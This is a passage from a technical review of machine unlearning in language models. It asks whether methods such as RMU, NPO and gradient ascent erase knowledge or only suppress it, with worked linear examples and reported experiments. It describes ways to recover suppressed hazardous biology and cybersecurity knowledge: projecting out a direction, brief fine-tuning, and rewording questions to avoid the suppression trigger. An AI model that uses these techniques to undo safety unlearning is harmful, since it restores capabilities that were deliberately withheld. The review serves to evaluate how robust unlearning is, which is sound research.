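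The count is for one matrix, but a language model has many matrices that take the same hidden state as input. Each would need its own correction, unless fine-tuning reverses the rotation at the layer that causes it. Either way, the repair is small compared with the model, and it doesn't grow with the number of facts. If one rotation hides a thousand dates, the correction that restores one date also restores the rest. This would explain why Deeb and Roger could recover some facts by retraining a model on others.

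### What the rotation argument assumes

The argument that a rotation explains why a little fine-tuning restores suppressed knowledge depends on three premises, any of which could be false even if the other two are true. The knowledge must be intact, the displacement must involve only a few directions, and gradient descent must correct it quickly.

Relearning experiments test whether the knowledge is intact. It would not be intact if training on some forgotten facts restored none of the others and the model needed as much training as an oracle. Deeb and Roger's results support the claim that facts from pretraining stay intact, but their birthdays experiment suggests that facts added by fine-tuning do not always stay intact.

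Comparing hidden states gives weaker evidence. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) fine-tuned a model on facts and then made it unlearn them. Unlearning moved the hidden states for those facts away from where fine-tuning had put them, but not back to where they were in the base model. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares the shifts caused by unlearning in image classifiers with those caused by retraining without the forget set. The directions of the two shifts were usually moderately to highly similar for forgotten images, but often had little or no similarity for retained ones. These results show that an unlearned model differs from one that never learned the data. This is consistent with suppression, but a model that had lost the knowledge could also differ in this way.

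Researchers can test whether the displacement involves only a few directions by running the same texts through the original and the unlearned model and subtracting the hidden states. The premise of a few directions is false if the differences spread over hundreds of directions, if correcting the largest few restores little accuracy, or if unlearning moves each fact in its own direction. Researchers can also test the premise directly by removing a single direction and measuring how much of the suppression disappears.

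The last premise is about training, because a small correction can exist without gradient descent finding it quickly. The two-number example shows how it could. Start with the old readout $r = (1, 0)$ and the rotated state $h' = (-1, 3)$, and train towards the right answer, 3, on half the squared error. A gradient step is

$$r \leftarrow r - \eta\,(r \cdot h' - 3)\,h'$$

With a step size of $\eta = 0.1$, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, one step gives the readout $r = (0.6, 1.2)$, which returns exactly 3 for the first state. The second state, $(5, 1)$, was not used in this step. The rotation turned it into $(-1, 5)$, for which the old readout returned $-1$. The new readout returns 5.4, close to the correct 5. Further steps on both states would lead to the exact repair, $(0, 1)$.

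The gradient is a multiple of the state it comes from, and the two rotated states point in similar directions, so training on the first also improves the second. If unlearning had moved them to orthogonal directions, training on one would not have helped the other. The premise would be false if researchers could identify a small correction that works and fine-tuning still took as many steps as an oracle needs.

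*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) derives a related result for image classifiers. The change in a forgotten class's score margin after a single gradient step depends largely on how well the average training example aligns with the average real image of that class. This alignment was negative for every forgotten class in a retrained model and mostly near zero or positive in unlearned models, which suggests that unlearned models can relearn a class more easily. But alignment didn't reliably predict recovery. Models unlearned with one method consistently scored higher on recovery even though their alignment was close to zero.

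*Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) found that some unlearned generative models regained a concept quickly, while others needed extensive fine-tuning. It hypothesizes that unlearning masked the concept or pushed the model slightly outside its normal range in the quick cases, and moved the concept to a different region of meaning in the slow ones, though the relationship was not simple.

### Erasing from a hidden state and erasing from the weights

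A projection deletes information from the hidden state at one layer, but not necessarily from the weights. In the example, an earlier layer computed $(3, 1)$ before the projection turned it into $(0, 1)$. If that layer's weights are unchanged, removing the projection restores the 3.

Unlearning could instead zero the row of weights that produced the 3. Fine-tuning would then have to rebuild that row. If earlier layers still carry the information the row used as input, this is a rank-1 change, which is even smaller than undoing a rotation. An empty hidden state at one layer is therefore not enough for structural removal.

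RMU's forget loss reaches zero only if every token of the forget set has the same hidden state, $c\,\mathbf{u}$, at the steered layer. That layer would then have lost everything that distinguishes one forgotten fact from another. This is much closer to a projection than to a shift, which would preserve the differences between states. But Li and colleagues updated only three layers, so the weights below those layers would still hold whatever they held before. Training doesn't usually bring the loss to zero, so some differences probably survive at the steered layer too.

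Hidden states can also contain a fact that the weights do not. If a prompt mentions that the first crewed Moon landing took place in 1969, the hidden states will contain the year, so finding it there with a probe is not evidence that the weights store it.

### What similarity scores can detect

Researchers often measure how much unlearning changed a model by running the same texts through it before and after, then comparing the two sets of hidden states with a similarity score. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares how the inputs relate to one another. Let each row of $X$ be the original model's hidden state for one input, and each row of $Y$ the unlearned model's state for the same input, after subtracting the average state from each set. The tables $K_X = XX^\top$ and $K_Y = YY^\top$ then contain the dot product of every pair of states, and linear CKA is

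$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(K_X K_Y)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(K_X^2)}\,\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(K_Y^2)}}$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The score runs from 0 to 1. A rotation turns $X$ into $XR^\top$, and since $XR^\top R X^\top = XX^\top$, the table of dot products stays the same and CKA remains exactly 1.

Principal-component similarity compares directions instead. The principal components of a set of hidden states are directions ordered by how much the states vary along them, from most (dominant) to least (minor). The score is the cosine of the angle between the first principal component before unlearning and the first one after. A rotation that turns this component lowers the score.

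The four states $(3, 0)$, $(-3, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$ are enough to compare the two measures. They vary most along the first coordinate.

| Change to the four states | CKA | Principal-component similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate by 90 degrees | 1 | 0 |
| Add the same vector to each | 1 | 1 |
| Double each | 1 | 1 |
| Delete the second coordinate | 0.99 | 1 |
| Delete the first coordinate | 0.11 | 0 |

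Principal-component similarity doesn't distinguish the harmless rotation from the deletion of the dominant coordinate. CKA does, but both scores barely change when the second coordinate is deleted, even though that deletion erases the difference between two of the states. A high score therefore shows that the dominant structure survived, but the model may still have lost a fact that depends on a minor direction.

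Experiments on real models have also found high similarity scores alongside large changes in behavior or learned features. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) trained LLaVA, a model that takes both text and images, to reject harmful text prompts. The success rate of harmful image prompts also fell, from 86% to 1%, although CKA for the hidden states on those images was still 0.95. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that hidden states kept a cosine similarity above 0.96 throughout ordinary fine-tuning, but the similarity fell as low as 0.557 when the same states were broken down into a large dictionary of learned features.

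### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025; published at ICML 2026) makes the most extensive use of these scores on unlearned language models. The experiments mainly used the open models Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with some tests repeated on Llama-3-8B and on Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. The material to be unlearned was abstracts of research papers, computer code or mathematics problems.

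Xu and colleagues compared gradient ascent and NPO, each with and without a retain term, and a method that trains on random labels. Later tests added RMU and several newer methods. The researchers gave a model either a single unlearning request or a series of up to 100. They then briefly fine-tuned it, usually on the forget set, and measured how well it predicted the tokens of forgotten and retained texts.

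The outcomes are classified by whether forgetting is reversible and whether it is catastrophic. Forgetting is reversible if relearning restores accuracy to about its original level, and catastrophic if the model loses its general ability as well as the targeted material. Each cell in the table gives accuracy in the original model, after unlearning, and after relearning.

| Regime | Example | Forgotten texts | Retained texts |
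|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, not catastrophic | Yi-6B, gradient difference, 1 request, learning rate $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 78.9% → 68.5% → 77.2% | 65.5% → 63.5% → 65.3% |
| Reversible, catastrophic | Yi-6B, gradient ascent, 100 requests, $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 78.9% → 9.1% → 80.0% | 65.5% → 6.2% → 64.9% |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | Yi-6B, gradient ascent, 100 requests, $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 78.9% → 0.0% → 2.1% | 65.5% → 0.0% → 1.8% |
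| Irreversible, not catastrophic (nearest case) | Qwen3-8B, gradient difference with WAGLE, 50 requests, $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 78.3% → 48.5% → 53.2% | 63.0% → 56.5% → 59.2% |

The last regime is the goal of unlearning, but Xu and colleagues say it remains difficult to reach. WAGLE, the method in the example, updates only the weights with the most influence on forgetting. Its result is less convincing than it looks because the WAGLE model relearned on unrelated text, while the other three models relearned on the forget set. In another of their experiments, unrelated text restored less than the forget set did.

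The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, had a large effect. With 100 requests, gradient ascent was reversible at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ but irreversible at $3 \times 10^{-5}$. RMU showed a similar pattern. At $3 \times 10^{-6}$, it lowered accuracy on forgotten texts to 48.9%, and relearning raised it to 79.8%. At $3 \times 10^{-5}$, accuracy fell to 2.3% and recovered only to 45.5%. On mathematics, a low rate was enough to cause lasting damage. After 100 requests at $5 \times 10^{-6}$, Qwen-2.5-7B scored zero on grade-school problems, and relearning did not help. Both the model and the task were different here, so either could explain the result.

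Most of these models were trained again on the forget set itself, so some of their recovery could be new learning. Xu and colleagues partly address this by also training on other data. After gradient ascent reduced Yi-6B to 0% on forgotten texts, training on retained texts brought it back to 75.9% and training on unrelated data brought it back to 65.7%. But predicting an abstract depends in large part on general knowledge of language, which the collapsed model had also lost. Without an oracle, it is unclear how much of the recovery came from knowledge of the particular texts.

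In the irreversible, catastrophic cases, as with the collapsed model in the TRIAGE experiments, the model may fail to relearn because it is damaged overall, rather than because the knowledge was removed.

### What the scores showed about these models

In the reversible runs, CKA and principal-component similarity generally stayed high or returned to near their earlier values after relearning. In the irreversible runs, both fell sharply in many layers and did not recover. Xu and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish the two regimes, and that measuring hidden states can help.

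They also measure how far the average hidden state moves in the plane of the original model's first two principal components, averaged over layers. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ reduced accuracy on forgotten texts to zero with a distance of 2.56, and relearning restored accuracy to 77.2%. With a learning rate of $6 \times 10^{-5}$, accuracy also fell to zero, but the distance was 33.85 and relearning restored accuracy to only 0.2%.

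This measure doesn't always predict recovery. NPO at $6 \times 10^{-5}$ moved the same model by 1.26, less than the gradient-ascent run that recovered, yet relearning brought accuracy to only 43.6%. Because the measure is built on two dominant directions, it can miss damage elsewhere.

These results give little evidence of a literal rotation. A rotation that turned the dominant direction would lower principal-component similarity and leave CKA at 1, but the two scores mostly rose and fell together. The dominant direction turned sharply in the irreversible cases, not in the easily reversed ones. In some runs on Qwen-2.5-7B, this direction changed only moderately while the average state moved a long way, which looks more like a shift than a rotation. A rotation among minor directions would change neither score, so the results don't rule one out.

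Xu and colleagues explain the regimes by how changes build up across layers. They write the unlearned weights of layer $i$ as $W_i + E_i$, where $E_i$ is the change. For two layers, leaving out the nonlinear steps between them, the difference in output comes from

$$(W_2 + E_2)(W_1 + E_1) - W_2W_1 = W_2E_1 + E_2W_1 + E_2E_1$$

Xu and colleagues expect forgetting to be reversible when changes are small and limited to a few layers, because terms with a single $E$ dominate. When changes are large and spread over many layers, the products accumulate and forgetting becomes irreversible. If each of 32 layers changes by 1% relative to its weights, the output changes by $1.01^{32} - 1$, or about 37%, in the worst case. With changes of 10%, the same formula gives about 2,000%.

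Changes near the output layer can drastically alter token probabilities while barely changing the hidden states in earlier layers, so accuracy can fall sharply even though the knowledge remains.

The account explains why damage grows suddenly with the learning rate, but the size of a change doesn't determine whether it can be reversed. For example, a large rotation is fully reversible, while projecting out a minor direction is a small change that is permanent at that layer. The account also predicts falling similarity scores only roughly, because principal-component similarity depends on the gap in variance between the first two components. When those variances are nearly equal, even a small change can turn the dominant direction a long way.

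### The missing test of a literal rotation

Researchers can test for a rotation directly by finding the orthogonal matrix that best maps one set of hidden states onto another, which mathematicians call the orthogonal Procrustes problem:

$$R^* = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \left\| XR - Y \right\|_F$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For unlearning, $X$ would hold the unlearned model's hidden states and $Y$ the original model's. A researcher could fit $R$ on some of the forgotten facts, apply it to the hidden states for other forgotten facts, and pass the result to the original model's later layers. If the model then gave the right answers, and a map fitted without the orthogonality condition did no better, the change in the hidden states would be close to a rotation.

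The method works on other pairs of models. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) fitted such maps between models trained separately on different languages. A sentence's hidden state in one model identified its counterpart in the other 0.2% of the time without a map and 88.7% of the time after a rotation. Unrestricted linear maps had a lower average error than rotations (0.439 against 0.689) but identified fewer counterparts.

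No study appears to have fitted an orthogonal map between a model's hidden states before and after unlearning. The closest work, *Rotation Control Unlearning* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), builds rotation into the method. It replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $(I + C)W$ and trains $C$ towards $C^\top = -C$. When $C$ is small and close to meeting this condition, $I + C$ is approximately a rotation, and scaling $C$ changes the angle and how much the model forgets. This shows that an approximate rotation can suppress knowledge, but it is not evidence that gradient ascent, NPO or RMU produce one, because here the training imposes the rotation.

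Other work finds rotations in the weights. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) describes post-training largely as a coordinated rotation of singular vectors, the input and output directions that a weight matrix pairs up. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) argues that fine-tuning tends to rotate these vectors rather than change the strength of the connection between each pair. The repair $WR^\top$ does the same, since it rotates the input directions of $W$ and leaves the strengths unchanged. But these studies concern ordinary training, and rotated singular vectors don't imply that unlearning rotated the hidden states.

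Literal rotation is therefore still a hypothesis about how unlearning works. The experiments are relevant to a broader claim, that unlearning often makes a roughly linear change in a few directions. This change could be a rotation, a shift, or an added component that disrupts later layers. A low-rank correction can undo any of these, as long as the weights can still produce the information, so the argument that fine-tuning restores knowledge with little training depends only on the broader claim.

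## How much of the suppression lies along a single direction

In the simplest linear account, unlearning hides knowledge by adding the same vector to every hidden state on the forget topic. If so, cancelling that vector should restore the knowledge without changing the weights. This is a cleaner test than relearning because fine-tuning may teach the model some of the answers it later gives, while deleting a direction from the hidden state only removes information.

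Researchers test this by comparing the hidden states of the original and unlearned models on the same texts. They take the average difference as a direction and project it out of the unlearned model's hidden states as the model answers questions.

Suppose a hidden state is $(0, 2)$ and the second number encodes the year of the Moon landing. Unlearning adds 10 to the first number, giving $(10, 2)$. The later layers then fail to produce the year because the first number is so much larger than the second. Projecting out the first number restores $(0, 2)$, and the later layers can produce the year again.

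### The flood in RMU models

Arditi and Chughtai ran this test in 2024 on the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released. They first compared its hidden states on hazardous prompts with those of the original model. At the layer where RMU applies its loss, the two sets began to differ sharply, and the unlearned model's hidden states became much larger in norm. Arditi and Chughtai concluded that RMU works mostly by training layers to add a large vector, unrelated to the question, to the hidden state on forget topics. On other topics, the trained layers do almost nothing.

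The noise also affects the model's answers to harmless questions. Łucki and colleagues asked the RMU model how to protect oneself from bacteria. It began with sensible advice about washing hands, soon misspelled "sanitizer", and then produced gibberish. The researchers suspect a feedback loop in which each word related to the forget topic adds more noise and makes the next words worse.

When Arditi and Chughtai removed the flood's direction, the model wrote coherently again, and its hidden states moved back towards the original ones in both direction and length. Strictly speaking, they removed two directions at once, one for biology and one for cybersecurity. Łucki and colleagues give the resulting accuracy on the biology questions as 54.2%, compared with 29.9% before the removal and 64.4% in the original model. The share of the lost accuracy that returned is

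$$\frac{54.2 - 29.9}{64.4 - 29.9} \approx 0.70$$

Arditi and Chughtai's own figures are about 71% for biology and 45% for cybersecurity. The cybersecurity figure is less reliable because RMU had lowered accuracy there by only about 15 points, so a small error changes that percentage a lot.

They divide RMU's effect into two mechanisms. The shallow one is the flood, which a projection can remove. The deeper one is whatever keeps the rest of the knowledge inaccessible after the flood is removed. Some of the repaired model's answers were fluent but differed from the original model's, and at least one contradicted a correct answer.

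Arditi and Chughtai explain the deeper mechanism in terms of neurons in the feed-forward layers. A neuron switches on for certain inputs and adds its own fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by how strongly it is on. RMU's training changed these vectors but not the conditions under which the neurons switch on. Suppose a neuron that responds to the forget topic used to add $(0, 2)$. If training changes this to $(10, 2)$, projecting out the first coordinate leaves $(0, 2)$, the neuron's whole original contribution. If training changes it to $(10, 0.5)$, the projection leaves $(0, 0.5)$, a quarter of what the neuron used to add. Arditi and Chughtai looked for direct evidence of neurons repurposed in this way, but their preliminary experiments were inconclusive.

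The "deep" part of the knowledge is everything that the removal failed to restore, whatever the reason, so it may still be in the weights.

### A direction for each layer

Łucki and colleagues computed a separate direction for each layer. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions. It also shows the results of fine-tuning the unlearned models on ten examples from the retain set, which contains general biology but none of the targeted material. They included DPO as an example of ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse.

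| Method | After unlearning | Directions removed | Ten retain examples | General accuracy before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 64.7% | 61.6% | 57.1% → 57.3% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 45.1% | 52.7% | 52.1% → 45.6% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 50.7% | 57.0% | 49.7% → 46.7% |

Łucki and colleagues recovered almost all of the accuracy that RMU had suppressed by removing a direction at each layer, without retraining the model. Accuracy on biology reached 64.7%, slightly above the original model's 64.4%, and accuracy on cybersecurity rose from 27.7% to 41.6%, close to the original 42.6%. Removing directions only at the three layers that RMU had trained was enough for full recovery on biology, and removing one only at the last of these layers gave 56.7%. RMU's change to the activations probably points in a somewhat different direction at each layer, so a single vector misses part of it.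 Łucki and colleagues may also have estimated the directions better, since they used different texts.

The directions computed using the original model probably do not carry over its knowledge, because each is an average over many questions and does not record which answer belongs to which question. Łucki and colleagues also estimated directions from the unlearned model alone, and these raised accuracy to between 52.5% and 54.6%. General accuracy fell by a few points, perhaps because these directions also included some of the ordinary difference between biology and other subjects.

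In another experiment, they altered the wording of the biology questions so that the flood did not start, without editing the weights or the hidden states. In one version, the RMU model scored within 2.2 percentage points of the original model on the same altered questions. This also suggests that most of the knowledge was still there and that RMU had made access to it depend on a trigger.

The directions explain less of the suppression under NPO and DPO. Removing them restored only part of the accuracy, and removing the direction at any single layer raised it to 38% at most. Output training therefore seems to spread its effect over many layers. Removing the directions also harmed these models' general ability, which may explain some of the shortfall. Fine-tuning on ten retain examples restored more accuracy than removing the directions did in both cases, and 1,000 examples restored the original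 accuracy under all three methods. Fine-tuning therefore repairs more than one direction per layer in the NPO and DPO models.

### Six unlearned models and a set of controls

The results above come from one model, Zephyr-7B. A researcher later repeated the test on six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared the measured directions with random ones and with a matched control direction. Before unlearning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 73.2% on the biology questions.

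The researcher first tested whether unlearning merely teaches a model to refuse. Earlier work had found that a single direction controls refusals in chat models. In one of the six models, removing this direction cut the refusal rate from 98% to 0%, but accuracy on the biology questions did not measurably improve (the 95% confidence interval excluded gains above 1.4 points). In that model at least, refusal and unlearning are separate mechanisms. The researcher found no clean refusal direction to test in the other five models.

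The next test used the average difference between the original and the unlearned model on forget texts, as Arditi and Chughtai had done. A third test fine-tuned each model on school mathematics problems unrelated to biology. In the table, ILU is an addition meant to help unlearning survive later fine-tuning, and IDK-AP trains a model to answer that it doesn't know.

| Method | Removing a direction | Fine-tuning on mathematics |
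|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0% → 53.9% | 28.1% → 69.5% |
| RMU with ILU | 34.3% → 57.9% | 34.0% → 57.8% |
| NPO | 26.6% → 56.4% | 26.8% → 49.3% |
| NPO with ILU | No confirmed recovery | 27.2% → 44.3% |
| IDK-AP | 34.9% → 42.1% | 35.2% → 40.4% |
| Gradient difference | No confirmed recovery | 26.4% → 54.1% |

Deleting the random directions or the matched one produced no significant recovery, so the effect depends on which direction is deleted. Even for RMU, the method that best fits the single-direction account, fine-tuning on mathematics problems restored 92% of the lost accuracy, while deleting the measured direction restored 57%, less than the 71% on Zephyr-7B.

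Several of the other rows are hard to interpret. Both NPO models wrote incoherent text whatever the question, so their higher scores may reflect a change in which option letter they favored rather than recovered knowledge. Fine-tuning also raised the gradient-difference model's general accuracy from 24.9% to 54.7%, which suggests that it repaired the whole model, including its biology knowledge.

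The researcher also read a small sample of the models' explanations for their answers. When removing the direction turned a wrong answer into a right one, the explanation supported the answer in 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for RMU with ILU. For questions that the models answered correctly both before and after the removal, the figures were 63% and 60%. The poor explanations are therefore partly due to the models' general weakness at explaining their answers, but multiple-choice accuracy still overstates how much usable knowledge the removal restored.

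### An English direction that works in other languages

A direction would be stronger evidence for a general mechanism if it also worked on facts that weren't used to find it. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* tested this with TOFU's facts about invented authors, translated from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, and the main unlearning method was DPO, which trained the models to say they didn't know.

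The researchers taught a model about all the authors and then made it unlearn a few of them. To find the direction, they took a copy of the model from before the unlearning and made it unlearn different authors. They averaged the resulting change in the hidden states on English questions about those authors, then subtracted this average vector at several layers of the model they wanted to test. They computed the vector without using the facts they hoped to recover.

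Subtracting it restored about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and about 90% in Gemma. It also restored part of the knowledge when the researchers asked questions in the other four languages, and a vector computed from Chinese questions worked in all five. Random vectors of the same size gave smaller and less consistent gains. The suppression must therefore have had a component shared across authors and largely independent of language.

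This component was not the whole change. The study splits the shift in the hidden state for question $i$ into two parts:

$$\Delta_i = g + \varepsilon_i$$

The vector $g$ is shared by all questions, while $\varepsilon_i$ is specific to each question. In most languages, $g$ stayed about the same size from layer to layer, but $\varepsilon_i$ grew towards the output. A single direction therefore describes the change better in the middle layers than in the last ones.

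Although the correction lay along a single direction, it was large. In the Qwen experiments, the vector subtracted at each of three neighboring layers was half as long as the hidden state for English and Chinese, and 0.8 times as long for the other languages. The result may not carry over to facts from pretraining, because the models had learned about the authors through fine-tuning.

### If RMU had succeeded completely

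Fully successful steering would be a problem for the linear account, because it would give every forget token the same hidden state, $c\,\mathbf{u}$, at the steered layer. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) gives the example of an invented author whose father is a florist and whose mother is a game developer. If the hidden states for both parents are the same, the later layers receive identical inputs, and the model must give the same answer about both parents' jobs.

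If RMU collapsed the hidden states of two inputs to the same multiple of $\mathbf{u}$, no linear map or nonlinear layer could separate them, and projecting out $\mathbf{u}$ would leave zero for both. A projection does restore knowledge in real RMU models, so their hidden states had not fully collapsed.

Shkabrii and colleagues split the loss in a way that helps explain why. For $m$ forget tokens with hidden states $h_j$ and average $\bar{h}$,

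$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \|h_j - c\,\mathbf{u}\|^2 = \|\bar{h} - c\,\mathbf{u}\|^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \|h_j - \bar{h}\|^2$$

The first term on the right is the distance from the average state to the target, and the second is the spread around the average. A shift removes the first term but does not change the second.

Let the father's state be $(1, 2)$, the mother's $(1, -2)$ and the target $(10, 0)$. The loss is 85, of which 81 comes from the distance and 4 from the spread. Adding 9 to the first coordinate of both states gives $(10, 2)$ and $(10, -2)$ and lowers the loss to 4. That is 95% of the possible reduction, but the two parents are as easy to tell apart as before.

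A network can also produce a shift more easily than a collapse. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so the trained layers can produce a shift by adding the same vector to every forget token. To produce a collapse, they would have to cancel whatever is particular to each token, which takes a different output for each one. If training stops early or a retain term limits it, the result will probably be mostly a shift.

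Łucki and colleagues' measurements on one prompt are consistent with this. After the first token that set off the flood, the hidden states of most later tokens had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with one another at the last trained layer. If the states have equal length and every pair has a similarity of exactly 0.8, their common part accounts for 80% of the squared length. The part particular to each token accounts for the other 20%, so its length is $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 45%, of the whole state's. At higher similarities, this part is smaller. The similarity fell to about 0.3 in later layers, which would have had little difference to amplify if the states had been identical. Some of the differences between tokens reflect grammar or position rather than facts.

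Even a complete collapse would leave the untrained layers below and above unchanged, so restoring the original weights of the three trained layers would recover the original model exactly. The only knowledge at risk is what those three layers contributed. Fine-tuning only the layers above would not help, because the information would no longer reach them, but fine-tuning that included the trained layers could let it through again. The geometry doesn't show how many training steps this would take.

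The accuracy that returns after a projection is therefore a lower limit on what the weights still hold. Recovery may be incomplete because the flood lies along other directions too, as it seems to in Zephyr-7B, or because the trained layers have stopped contributing something useful. The projection can also delete useful information. In the example, both parents' states originally had a 1 in the first coordinate, and projecting out that coordinate removes the 1 along with the flood.

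### Choosing the direction that works best

Trying many directions and reporting the best one makes suppression look simpler than it is. This is only a minor concern for the RMU results, because the direction is an average difference calculated without using test accuracy, and RMU's design fixes in advance which layers matter.

The concern that picking the best result inflates the score is stronger for output training. In the comparison of six models, the researcher tried 16 combinations of layers and averaging methods for each of the four methods not based on RMU. With 1,273 biology questions and a true accuracy of 30%, chance alone would shift a score by roughly 1.3 points, so the best of 16 independent scores would be about 2.3 points too high on average. This rough estimate is a sizable part of IDK-AP's gain of 7.2 points but a small part of NPO's 29.8.

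The multilingual study is more likely to overstate recovery, because its researchers tuned the strength of the correction and the number of layers on the same forgotten facts they used to measure it. They describe the result as an upper bound. Each forget set covered two authors, 1% of the total, and had 40 questions. At 50% accuracy, a score on 40 questions has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the best setting could easily look several points better than it is. Choosing the best setting this way could not account for a recovery of 90%, but it makes the exact percentages uncertain.

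Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, acknowledge a similar problem. They take a question about a concept such as Harry Potter, remove the identifying details, and subtract the model's hidden state for the stripped question from its hidden state for the original. The resulting vectors tend to point the same way for concepts that the model knows and scatter for invented ones. Their best measure separated the two groups by more than 21 standard deviations, but they had chosen the layer at which the groups differed most, and they say the effect would be smaller if the choice did not use the labels. When they chose layers without labels and tried to predict how much knowledge unlearned models would recover from examples in the prompt, the strongest correlations were about 0.5 in absolute value. Prediction is a harder task than separating the groups, so the choice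 of layer explains only part of the difference between the two results.

How the direction was selected matters less for showing that the knowledge is still in the weights, because one direction that restores it is enough. Judging how simple the suppression is requires measuring how much an untuned direction restores. For RMU on Zephyr-7B, one such direction restores roughly 70% of the lost accuracy on biology, and using one for each trained layer restores nearly all of it. For output training, some models have a common direction, but using it usually leaves a large part of the suppression in place.

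## Why training on outputs leaves the capability inside

Removing a direction restores only part of what output training suppresses, so it doesn't show whether the rest is still in the weights. Much of it probably is. A network can produce the same outputs with many different weight settings, including some that lack the machinery behind the unwanted knowledge and some that have it but don't use it. Output training starts from a model that has the machinery and stops changing the weights once the outputs are right, so it tends to end at a nearby setting where most of the machinery is intact.

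A network with two weights is enough to show this. It multiplies its input by $w$ to form an internal feature, then multiplies the feature by $u$ to produce the output. With $w = 2$ and $u = 1$, an input of 1 gives an output of 2. Unlearning trains this output towards zero on the loss $\frac{1}{2}(uw)^2$, with the steps

$$u \leftarrow u - \eta\,u w^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,u^2 w$$

When the steps are small, $u^2$ and $w^2$ fall by the same amount, so $w^2 - u^2$ stays at 3. Training stops when $u$ reaches 0 and the output vanishes. At that point $w$ is $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, so the internal feature keeps 87% of its strength.

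An oracle that never learned this output might have small random starting weights, say 0.01 each. Its output would be 0.0001, almost the same as the unlearned network's. But when both are trained towards an output of 2 with a step size of 0.01, the unlearned network reaches 1.8 in about 60 steps and the oracle in about 300. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the surviving $w$ in the unlearned network makes $u$ grow quickly.

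The head start depends on the starting weights. If $u$ and $w$ had both started at $\sqrt{2}$, unlearning would have shrunk them together, leaving neither large enough to speed up relearning.

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, built a deliberately extreme case. They taught small language models invented facts, then subtracted 10 from the scores of the tokens in the answers each model was meant to forget, and changed nothing else. In 12 of 45 combinations of model and random seed, the altered model passed every test they ran on its outputs, although it still contained all of the knowledge.

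### Matching a model that never learned

A fixed penalty on the scores is artificial, and ordinary training might behave differently. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this by training on the outputs of an oracle, the best target that output training could have. They used small models they had trained themselves, so real oracles were available.

In the language version, Korean was the capability to forget. The reference model, with 100 million parameters, was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. The oracle had the same design but was trained only on the English.

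The arithmetic version used models with 300 million parameters. The reference model learned all four operations from equations and short word problems mixed with English text. The oracle learned only addition and subtraction, and its training data had more English text in place of the multiplication and division problems.

Lee and colleagues then trained the reference model to copy the oracle's next-token probabilities on all the data, including the Korean texts and the multiplication and division problems. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

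$$\text{KL} = \sum_i p_i^{\text{oracle}} \log \frac{p_i^{\text{oracle}}}{p_i^{\text{student}}}$$

where $i$ runs over the vocabulary. It is zero only when the two models give every token the same probability. They trained a second student on the same loss, starting from random weights. The loss approached zero for both students.

Finally, they fine-tuned both students and the oracle on the forgotten material for 500 steps, using about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million tokens of arithmetic mixed with English. They did this at ten learning rates, from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$, and tested the models on new material every five steps. For each test, they used the best score that any learning rate had produced.

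| Model | Starting weights | Trained to match the oracle | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Random | No | Slow |
| Student from the reference model | Reference model | Yes | Fast |
| Student from random weights | Random | Yes | About as slow as the oracle |

The student that started from the reference model relearned faster in both settings and at every learning rate. Judged by how much training relearning took, its Korean and multiplication abilities were suppressed rather than removed, even though its outputs matched those of a model that never had either ability.

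### Why the random student matters

Comparing the first student only with the oracle would leave other explanations open. The student had processed a great deal of Korean text while learning to copy the oracle, which had processed none, and that exposure might have taught the student something useful about Korean. Copying another model's probabilities might also make a network faster at learning anything afterward.

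The random student's results rule out both explanations. That student trained on the same texts with the same targets and loss, yet it had almost no head start. The two students differed in their starting weights, so the first student's advantage must have come from knowledge already in the reference model.

The old machinery also survived a long matching run, in which the language students trained on the pretraining data at the same peak learning rate as in pretraining. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, should in principle wear away machinery that the model no longer uses. But under Lee and colleagues' settings, it removed at most 0.004% of a weight per step. At that rate, halving an unused weight would take about 17,000 steps, many more than the run probably had.

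Practical unlearning methods work without an oracle to copy, and Lee and colleagues found that they were no more robust than copying one. One such method, gradient difference, raised the reference model's loss on Korean from 3.5 to more than 30, while its loss on English rose by at most 0.14. The model still relearned Korean quickly, but a fresh network trained on the unlearned model's outputs learned it much more slowly.

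These methods also change outputs on a much narrower range of text. Yang and Yeung compared unlearned models with a reference model retrained without the forgotten facts. Models that matched the reference well on the phrasings used in training still predicted new paraphrases of the facts too well. Their loss on the paraphrases was 2.82 nats below the level for facts never learned, a factor of about 17 in probability. Of the models Yang and Yeung produced with loss-based methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, 77–87% failed a held-out test because they still predicted reworded facts too well.

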